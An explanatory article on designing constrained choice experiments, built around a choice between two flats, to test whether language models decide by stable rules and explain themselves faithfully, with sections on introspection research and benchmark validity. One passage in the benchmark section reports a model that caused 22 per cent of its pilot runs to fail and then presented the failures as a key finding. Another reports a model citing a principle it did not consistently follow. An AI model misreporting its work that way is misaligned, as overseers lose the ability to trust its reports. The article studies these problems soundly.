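# Designing constrained experiments to test whether language models make decisions and can explain them

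## What it means for a language model to decide and to explain

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and people now ask them to choose between options such as treatments, job applicants and places to live. A model will usually name an option and, if asked, give a reason, but neither shows how it made the choice. It may have weighed the options by a consistent rule, or it may have named the first one listed. Its reason may describe what produced the answer, or it may only resemble reasons people usually give. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart with constrained experiments, which are short, artificial choice tasks. The researchers fix the options, limit the answer to a letter or a number, and change one thing at a time.

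Suppose a model has to choose between two flats. Flat A has large south-facing windows, costs £1,200 a month and is 15 minutes from work. Flat B is dim, costs £1,050 a month and is 35 minutes from work. The model answers "A" and adds, "I chose it for the light."

### From text to a choice

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33, and other words share the rest. The program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and computes new probabilities from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature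 zero, the program takes the most likely token. At higher settings, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

An experimenter can therefore measure a choice without interpreting a long written answer. If the prompt, the text given to the model, ends with "I would choose flat", the experimenter compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same method for judging the tone of a sentence, with "positive" and "negative" as the candidates. The probabilities also give more information than the printed letter, since a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.51 may both print "A".

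A language model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token position. These lists are the model's hidden states, and they contain whatever the model has computed about the flats by the time it answers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the hidden states, such as which flat is brighter. They can also use a method called steering, in which they add a chosen list of numbers to the hidden states and observe how the output changes.

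The model's own parameters, confusingly also called weights, stay fixed from one question to the next. Training sets them, at first by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning changes them further by training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A prompt changes only the context and the hidden states. This difference matters when an experimenter wants to give a model a preference and then ask about it. If the experimenter writes "light matters most" in the prompt, the model can copy that sentence when asked for its reasons. The experimenter can instead fine-tune the model on hundreds of choices in which bright flats win, so that no sentence states the rule.

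The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it produces an answer, including the part of the answer it has already written. If the question "why?" follows in the same window, the model generates its explanation from text that includes its answer, "A", and can work backwards from it. A fresh window contains none of its earlier answers. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. This text can influence the answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, but it does not necessarily describe the computation in the hidden states. It may also be unavailable afterwards. Anthropic's *Context windows*, documentation from the time of its Claude 4.6 models, explains that in ordinary conversation the system strips earlier reasoning text before the next turn. A model asked one turn later to explain its choice of flat may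 therefore have only the two listings and the letter "A" to work from.

### Four claims about the two flats

Someone who reads "I chose it for the light" is likely to accept four claims at once. Each of the claims in the table can be false even when those above it are true.

| Claim | With the two flats | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs a choice | The answer names flat A | The answer praises both flats and picks neither |
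| The choice follows a stable decision rule | Over many pairs, light, rent and distance predict which flat wins | The model names whichever flat comes first, or switches when only the wording changes |
| An internal state causes the choice | Hidden states come to favour flat A, and the answer "A" results from that | Researchers remove or reverse the supposed preference and the answer stays the same |
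| The model can report the rule or the cause | "I chose it for the light" | Light turns out to carry no weight in the model's choices |

A choice counts as a decision when it depends systematically on the features of the options and is caused by an internal state that favours one of them. The first three claims together amount to this definition. The fourth concerns the self-explanation, which is the model's own statement of what led to its choice.

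A decision rule maps the features of the options to a choice. The simplest kind adds up attribute weights, which set how much each feature counts for or against an option. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5 for light, flat A scores 5 and flat B scores 2. Flat A also costs £150 more in rent and is 20 minutes closer. One rule gives two points per step of light, subtracts one point per £50 of rent and ignores travel time. Flat A gains six points on light, loses three on rent and wins by three. Another rule ignores light and subtracts one point per £50 of rent and one point per five minutes of travel. Flat A gains four points on travel time, loses three on rent and wins by one. A model following either rule would choose flat A and could output "I chose it for the light", but that explanation is true only under the first rule. If the experimenter lowers flat A's light score to 2, the first rule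 gives flat B and the second still gives flat A.

Changing one listing does not always reveal whether a feature influenced the choice. If light and distance both counted heavily, the model might still choose flat A when the listing describes it as dark, even though light had contributed to the original choice. Experimenters therefore vary the features across many pairs of flats and estimate the weight of each feature.

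The third claim also needs a narrow reading, which is that the model has a state favouring one flat and that its answer depends on that state. Some internal cause of the letter "A" always exists, because a language model computes everything through hidden states. A probe that reads the brightness of flat A from the hidden states does not establish the claim, because a model can represent a fact without using it to choose.

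### Faithfulness, grounding and privileged access

A self-explanation can be right in several senses, and the experiments need separate words for them.

A self-explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's actual behaviour. If "I chose it for the light" is faithful, reading it should help someone predict what the model does when the windows are smaller. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having other models predict how 18 recent models would answer slightly altered questions, with and without the original explanation. The explanations cut the predictors' errors by 11 to 37 per cent, but 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the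 sexes were exchanged.

Other researchers define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning inside the model. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, every test of it relies on a proxy, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. A single reversed choice may therefore reflect the randomness of sampling. Tests based on the behavioural definition have this problem too, but they can address it through the number of times the test is repeated.

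A self-report is grounded when the state or process it describes causes it, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. A model that says it chose a flat "for the light" could also be accurate but ungrounded. It may favour bright flats and, separately, have learned from property advertisements to mention light. To test for grounding, researchers change the internal preference and see whether the stated reason changes with it. However, even a correct new report can arise by a route that does not involve the preference, a problem known as causal bypassing.

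Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and similar resources lacks. Li's criterion in *Introspective Interpretability* is that the model must explain itself better than a second model that has equal training and computation and sees the same inputs and outputs. A second model shown the two listings and the answer "A" may well guess "the light" as the reason. If it is right as often as the first model over many such choices, the first model's reports, though true, don't show privileged access.

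### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence

Psychologists have met the same difficulty in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a bias to the right.

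Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation explain their choice by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, not by remembering how they made it. The knit or sheerness of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, while its place on a table is not. On this account, explanations will often be correct, but only when the real cause is the one that anybody would guess.

Nisbett and Bellows tested that prediction in an experiment reported in the 1977 article. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled a cup of coffee. The readers judged the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. Observers who had never seen the file estimated how such details would sway a person in general. On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' estimates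 correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' estimates correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. On how much they liked her, the readers' estimates correlated −0.31 with the true effects and 0.89 with the observers' estimates. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. This criterion is close to the modern test for privileged access.

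Researchers still dispute how far the results discredit human self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the other causes people named may also have mattered. In studies of trained professionals, they also found some correspondence between the weights people said they gave to attributes and the weights they actually gave. Critics who reanalysed the applicant study concluded that the readers had some access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas the proper object of introspection is the process itself. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that no experimental programme had continued the work of Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited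 article.

The lesson for language models still holds despite these objections, because it depends only on the comparison with the observer. Almost anyone would give "the light" as a reason for picking a bright flat, so a model that gives this reason, even correctly, provides very little evidence that it can explain its own decisions. It would provide more by correctly reporting that it preferred whichever flat came second.

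Models also have unusually many plausible reasons to draw on, since their training text is full of people explaining themselves. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect such inventions, arguing that a model that spends most of its training predicting what other authors wrote gains little from examining itself. This argument is about what training rewards, so some capacity for accurate self-report may have developed anyway.

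### The dispute over "introspection"

Researchers who agree on what a model did in an experiment can still disagree about whether to call it introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose what they call a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They accept a model that estimated its own sampling temperature from how predictable its text was as a minimal case of introspection.

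Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. In their analogy, someone takes a sleeper's temperature and shows the sleeper the thermometer on waking, and the sleeper correctly announces a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would reserve "introspection" for a process that tells a system about its own states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. That seems the better definition for anyone who hopes to learn from a model's reports, since a report that an outsider could match adds nothing to what the outsider already knows.

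Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report of its own internal state. The report must be accurate and grounded in that state. The state must also influence the report internally, so that the model does not infer its state from text it has already written. The fourth condition is that the report must draw on a representation of the state itself. Suppose researchers stimulate a model until it is disposed to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and complete the sentence with "love" without having registered anything about its own state. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

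In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) define a strong sense of introspection that requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own first-order states. They note that a simple rule could reliably report tampering by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold, without monitoring internal states as such. In the flats example, a single hidden preference for brightness might produce both the answer "A" and the word "light". The report would then be accurate and causally linked to the preference, which satisfies the functional definition, but it would meet the stronger definition only if the model also represented that preference as a fact about itself.

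Recent experiments have not settled the argument, partly because researchers disagree about whether detecting a change in a model's internal state counts as introspection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept a prompt's wording fixed and altered the hidden state at one of ten token positions. Three small open models named the altered position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that detecting such changes reflects a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly is introspective access, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect that something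 has happened without reliably identifying what, and they argue that leading theories of human introspection allow for such a mechanism.

None of these definitions requires consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying it, and Lindsey leaves subjective experience aside. Even the second-order condition concerns what a system represents and how it computes, which researchers can investigate without deciding whether the system is conscious. A model that says "I chose it for the light" could also meet the conditions of faithfulness, grounding and privileged access without experiencing light or anything else.

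## Why a high benchmark score does not show either ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers often take those scores as measures of abilities such as reasoning. To test whether a model makes decisions, someone might write several hundred choices between two flats, ask experts to mark the better flat in each pair, and count how often the model picks the same one. A score of 90 per cent would show that the model usually picks the flat the experts prefer, but not whether it weighed anything in choosing or could report how it chose.

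### From a score to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. A score records how a model did on the task according to the metric, so any claim about the phenomenon needs further assumptions.

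With the flats, the count shows only that the model gave the marked answer nine times out of ten on these pairs, in this wording. To predict the same success on new pairs, the experimenter has to assume that the original pairs were a fair sample and that the model had not seen them before.

That second assumption often fails because training text can include test material, a problem called contamination. When other researchers gave models new questions similar to those in GSM8K, performance dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They note that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers also tend to keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, so models can become tailored to the benchmark even if its questions never appear in their training text. *Quantifying construct validity in large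 language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically.

Contamination can affect tests of self-explanation too. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study has been in print since 1977, so a model's explanation that position may have influenced its choice could be copied from the published result. Testing with newly invented flats prevents this kind of copying.

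Even if the model does equally well on new pairs, its answers depend on several abilities. It has to read the rents, subtract one from the other and reply in the required format, and a low score could come from a failure at any of these. A high score does not show how the model reached its answers, because different processes can produce the same right answers.

### Two models with the same score

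Suppose the experts apply the earlier rule of two points for each step of light, minus one point for each £50 of rent. The benchmark has ten pairs, and in every pair the brighter flat costs more. One model applies the experts' rule but gets one pair wrong, so it scores nine. Another model picks the brighter flat and ignores the rent. In nine of the ten pairs, the extra light adds more points than the extra rent subtracts, so this model also scores nine. In general, the score of a model that uses a single cue equals the share of items on which that cue gives the right answer.

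The two models fail on different pairs. The model that weighs both attributes missed a pair whose totals were only one point apart, while the other missed the only pair in which the dimmer flat was the right answer. A reported average of 90 per cent hides this difference. Even an experimenter who looked at the individual answers could conclude little from it, since one wrong answer may be a slip.

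The experimenter therefore adds ten pairs in which the dimmer flat should win. In one pair, flat A scores 4 for light and flat B scores 3, but flat A costs £150 more. Flat A gains two points for light and loses three for cost, so flat B should win by one point.

| How the model chooses | Original ten pairs | Ten added pairs | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs light against rent, with occasional slips | 9 | 9 | 18 (90%) |
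| Picks the brighter flat | 9 | 0 | 9 (45%) |
| Picks the cheaper flat | 1 | 10 | 11 (55%) |

The added pairs are diagnostic, meaning the rival rules predict different answers to them. They would not be enough on their own, because a model that always picked the cheaper flat would get them all right. Even the combined set can fail to rule out other shortcuts. If the flats in the added pairs were all one step apart in light, and the brighter flat was at least two steps ahead whenever it was the right answer in the original pairs, a model could do well by looking only at the size of that difference and ignoring rent. Recovering a decision rule from choices requires pairs that vary each attribute independently.

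Graders who mark explanations have the same problem. Both models that scored nine could write "I weighed the light against the rent" and earn a mark for a sensible reason, although the statement is false for the model that ignored rent. To judge whether the statement is true, the graders would need to know how that model chooses, and they cannot learn that from its benchmark score.

### Construct validity

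Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a thing a construct, and the degree to which a test measures it is the test's construct validity. A test can fall short in two main ways.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. The original ten pairs were meant to test how a model trades light against rent, but a model that ignored rent would lose marks on only one of them. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. One model might lose marks because it writes "the first flat" where the scoring program accepts only "A", and another might gain marks because its training data included the answers.

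Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom defends, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores. The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour.

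Freiesleben thinks the causal account demands too much when applied to language models. Researchers who study their internal workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, and have not shown that anything inside a model corresponds to "reasoning". This is a strong objection to broad benchmarks but a weaker one to a constrained experiment on decisions. Such an experiment also relies on a causal claim, that an internal state favouring flat A produces the answer "A". But a preference between two flats is about as narrow as the behaviours whose mechanisms researchers have already found, so an experimenter can reasonably hope to test the claim directly.

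### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well existing benchmarks support the claims people make from them. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out off-topic articles. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, how it did so and what its creators claimed.

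Almost every article had a weakness. About 78 per cent defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61 per cent of the benchmarks treated the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities, which makes a single score hard to interpret. Just over 12 per cent took all their test items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27 per cent took some of them from such datasets. Only 53 per cent of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

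These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those from 2025 and 2026. Even with a generous allowance for these limits, the lack of statistical testing would still be a widespread problem.

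The review ends with eight recommendations. The table applies each of them to the choice between flats.

| Recommendation | With the flats |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what counts as a decision, and test the rule and its internal cause separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check separately that the model can read the listings, compare the rents and answer in the required format |
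| Build a representative dataset | Cover the whole range of light and rent, and include reworded and reordered pairs |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If the pairs come from an older test, report the changes and compare scores on both versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Write new listings and keep some of them unpublished |
| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the number of pairs and report the uncertainty of each score |
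| Analyse the errors | Look for a pattern in the wrong answers, such as failure whenever the dimmer flat should win |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why these choices bear on the claim, and what they leave out |

Error analysis is the recommendation most likely to expose the model that uses only light. Bean and colleagues found that GSM8K's creators had not done one, though other researchers later sorted the errors on it into types and used them to guide improvements. Bean and colleagues still judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of school maths performance. They had doubts about treating it more broadly as a test of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

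A benchmark could follow all eight recommendations and still measure only whether answers are correct. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer. This is true of decisions and self-explanations, so their definitions have to include the process, and testing them requires more than checking answers against a key.

### Placing a benchmark in a theory of abilities

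Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down a theory of how abilities relate to one another, called a nomological network, before they build any benchmark. Freiesleben illustrates the proposal's four steps using reasoning as the example ability.

Researchers first specify the network. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers then design a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence. Its items must represent the task, and its scores should agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. If people will use the scores to choose a model for a practical job, the scores must also predict success at that job.

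Next, the researchers combine the task scores into a score for each broad ability and check whether the scores of many models fit the theory. The theory treats reasoning as related to working memory but distinct from emotional intelligence, so reasoning scores should rise and fall with working memory scores and be independent of emotional intelligence scores. If the results conflict with the theory, the researchers have to revise either the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben concedes that there is no simple way to tell which is wrong, but would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature.

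This procedure would improve a benchmark for decisions. A network might link weighing attributes to staying consistent when the wording changes and to responding sensibly when the rent rises. The model that ignores rent would do badly on the rent test, so adding that test would expose a failure that was not visible in the original score. However, the improvement comes from the new items. A correlation across hundreds of models shows that two abilities tend to go together, but any one model may be an exception.

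The network would be difficult to draw for self-explanation. Freiesleben starts from human psychology because its theories of reasoning are mature and because people will interpret "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, but psychologists have no comparably settled theory of how people know the causes of their own choices. A benchmark that scores the plausibility of explanations might also pass the statistical checks for the wrong reason, if models that write well also tend to choose well.

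### Estimating abilities from many scores

Another way to repair benchmarks is to combine many of them. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that many imperfect maths benchmarks together can estimate that ability better than any one of them. The difficulty is working out which abilities produce the scores.

Social scientists use latent factor models for this purpose. In the simplest version, a model's score on a benchmark is

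score = loading × ability + error,

where the loading expresses how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. Researchers observe only the scores. They infer the loadings and abilities from which scores rise and fall together across many models. With language models this tends to go wrong, because larger models do better on most benchmarks. The main "ability" that emerges is often little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters.

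Computer scientists have approached the problem through scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size. One version, observational scaling laws, compresses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. Kearns objects that this method does not account for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks, and its main number again tends to track size.

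Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model that combines the two approaches. In outline, a language model's size affects several abilities, which in turn affect its benchmark scores, with some error. Kearns fitted the structured capabilities model to a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. It fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it no longer produced the dominant factor that resembled size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

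These are real gains for estimating abilities from scores, but they cannot separate the two models that both scored nine on the flats, because any calculation based on their identical totals must give the same result. More benchmarks would help only if some contained items on which the two models behave differently. Averaging also removes only errors that vary from one benchmark to the next. If bright flats nearly always win in every benchmark, a model that looks only at light will seem good at weighing attributes, however many scores the researcher collects. And if no benchmark checks a model's stated reasons against its choices, the scores do not directly measure self-explanation.

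### Top index scores and failed work tasks

Recent results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show how much a combined score can leave out. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, the group combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

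The model with the higher overall score on the index can still score lower on part of it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167.

Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues caution that a model may earn its marks on the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble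 turning them into workable experiments.

A month later Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. A leading index score therefore did not mean that a model could take over Epoch's work.

Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, but an average over a wider range of work can also mislead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. A company that used only the overall ranking to pick a model for writing software could choose badly.

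More realistic tasks do not reveal how a model makes decisions either. Graders can see that a chart is cluttered without knowing why the model put so much into it. One of Epoch's tasks also produced an example of construct-irrelevant variance. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a pilot experiment on other models, limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experimenter who made the same mistake in a choice task could conclude that a model was unable to decide when it had only reached the output limit.

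### What benchmarks can do and constrained experiments cannot

Benchmarks are still useful. Most are public, so other people can repeat the measurement, and every model is tested on the same items. A company choosing a model to fill in tax forms may need to know only that success on past forms predicts success on future ones. Benchmarks also reveal trends. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months, though it acknowledges that its method has most of the limitations of the benchmarks it uses.

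For such purposes, how a model reaches its choice matters mainly when conditions change. Suppose one model weighs light against rent and another looks only at light. In a market where extra light is usually worth its price, they give equally good advice. If the price of bright flats doubles, the second model will still recommend them. A benchmark built from the old market would not reveal this, but an experiment that varied rent and light independently would.

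The experiment gives up breadth to achieve this. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that benchmarks favour clean, closed tasks, which a computer can grade quickly, and so they represent messy work poorly. A choice between two invented flats with a one-letter answer is cleaner and more closed than almost any benchmark item. A model that weighs light and rent consistently in that choice may stop doing so when it has to search for flats itself, cope with missing information or talk to a client who keeps changing the budget.

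Researchers can recover some breadth by repeating the design with job applicants, medical treatments and other kinds of choice. They would need to report each result separately, because an average could again hide that a model weighs attributes in one kind of choice and follows a single cue in another.

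## Testing whether choices follow a stable rule

Before choosing diagnostic pairs, the experimenter writes down the claim and the rival explanations that the pairs must distinguish it from. For the flats, the claim might be that the model gives fixed weights to light, rent and floor area and picks the flat with the higher total. Four other explanations could also account for sensible-looking answers.

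| Rival account | What the model would do | How the design exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Favour the first flat listed, or the letter "A" | Show every pair in both orders |
| A single cue | Pick the brighter flat, whatever the rent | Include pairs in which the brighter flat should lose |
| Common human preferences | Give the answer most people would give | Compare its weights with those of people or other models |
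| Random noise | Answer without any pattern | Repeat trials and predict choices on new pairs |

A model that chooses by common human preferences can still be following a stable rule. Those preferences are a rival explanation only when the claim is about a particular model, for example that some training led it to favor light. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on randomly assigned preference weights, which it could not infer from common sense.

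### Building the trials

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to answer only "A" or "B", names a character, and lists two options with five numerical attributes each. In one item, the model had to choose a central vacuum system for Jason Bourne. One system had 597 air watts of suction and a 45-foot hose, and the other had 926 air watts and a 31-foot hose. They also differed in noise, capacity and filtration. This format suits tests for a stable rule because the attributes are numerical, so an experimenter can generate as many new pairs as necessary, vary each attribute independently, and calculate which option each rival rule predicts.

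Plunkett and colleagues gave each choice its own context window. A model that can see its earlier answers may continue their pattern, so choosing the brighter flat ten times in one conversation is weaker evidence of a stable rule than choosing it in ten separate windows. Requiring a one-letter answer prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before it chooses. Models that reason first may choose differently, so the experimenter has to decide whether the claim is about choices made with or without written reasoning.

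Each pair should appear in both orders. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that models can favour the letter "A" as well as the first position. If the first flat is always labelled "A", swapping the flats balances both biases but does not separate them. Separating them requires some trials in which the first flat is labelled "B". *GYROval* treats reordering as the only workable remedy when researchers use a model through a company's interface and see only its text. Showing two options in both orders doubles the number of trials. Longer lists are harder to balance. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models given 160 candidates mostly picked ones near the start, and that early-position trends were similar when the numbering ran backwards.

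*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) requires two labels for the same option to have the same probability. An experimenter can check this by listing the same flat twice, as "A" and as "B". Since the flat is identical, any departure from an even split directly measures the model's bias toward one listing.

The wording should vary too, but only in ways that give the model no reason to choose differently. "Which flat do you prefer?" and "Which flat would you choose?" should get the same answer. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), calling a purchase a special treat instead of a normal one increased models' choice of a premium product by 248 per cent, and paying by gift card instead of from a bank account increased it by 36 per cent. The first shift need not be an inconsistency, because a person might sensibly spend more on a treat, but the second is harder to justify.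 Before seeing the results, the experimenter should decide which changes ought to make no difference.

### The linear rule and a worked item

Rent in pounds and floor area in square metres are on different scales, so the experimenter first normalises them. Plunkett and colleagues divide the difference between the two options on an attribute by the range of that attribute:

d = (value for A − value for B) / (largest value − smallest value)

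The linear rule multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results. It selects A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. This is the same as choosing the option with the larger weighted sum of normalised attributes.

Suppose the weights are +80 for light, −40 for rent and +20 for floor area. Light runs from 0 to 10, rent from £800 to £1,400, and floor area from 40 to 90 square metres.

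| Attribute | Flat A | Flat B | Difference (A − B) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 7 | 5 | 0.2 | +80 | +16 |
| Rent | £1,300 | £1,000 | 0.5 | −40 | −20 |
| Floor area | 60 m² | 65 m² | −0.1 | +20 | −2 |
| Sum | | | | | −6 |

A model that weighs all three attributes picks flat B, while a model that uses only the attribute with the most weight, light, picks flat A. The item therefore separates the two rules, even though light counts most in both.

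The worked item does not separate every pair of rules. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) sets out three standard rules from psychology. Weighted Additive is the linear rule, Take The Best decides by the most important attribute on which the options differ, and Tallying counts how many attributes favour each option, ignoring the size of the differences. In the worked item, rent and floor area favour flat B and only light favours flat A, so Tallying picks B, as Weighted Additive does. A second item with differences of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 separates these two rules. The weighted sum is now 40 − 4 − 2 = 34, which favours flat A, while Tallying still picks B by two attributes to one.

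The weights also depend on the range of values tested for each attribute. A weight of −40 for rent means that moving from the lowest to the highest rent in the experiment lowers a flat's score by 40 points. If the experimenter halved the range, the same effect per pound would produce a weight of −20. Statements such as "light matters twice as much as rent" are therefore true only for the ranges tested.

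### Recovering the weights from choices

In a real experiment the weights are unknown, and the researcher has to estimate them from the choices. The usual method is logistic regression, which relates the differences between the options to the probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃

The β coefficients are the estimated weights, and b measures any tendency to choose "A" when the flats are equal. A computer searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. A single choice is not enough to estimate the weights, but choices across many pairs can show, for example, that an increase in rent reduces a flat's chance of being chosen more than an equal decrease in floor area does.

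Suppose the estimates are 8, −4 and 2, in the same proportions as the weights above, and b is zero. For the worked item, z is −0.6, so the model should choose flat A about 35 per cent of the time. Doubling every coefficient would leave the relative weights unchanged but reduce that figure to 23 per cent. The overall size of the coefficients therefore reflects how consistently the model follows the rule.

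Now suppose b is 1, so the model leans towards "A". In the original order, "A" is the brighter flat, z is 0.4, and the model answers "A" 60 per cent of the time. When the experimenter swaps the flats, "A" becomes the cheaper one, z rises to 1.6, and the model answers "A" 83 per cent of the time. Across both orders, the model picks the cheaper flat about 62 per cent of the time, but anyone who tested only the original order would conclude that it prefers the brighter one.

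If a model follows a rule perfectly, larger coefficients always fit its choices better, so the estimates can grow without limit. Plunkett and colleagues kept the estimates finite by using a Bayesian version of the regression that starts by assuming the coefficients are near zero.

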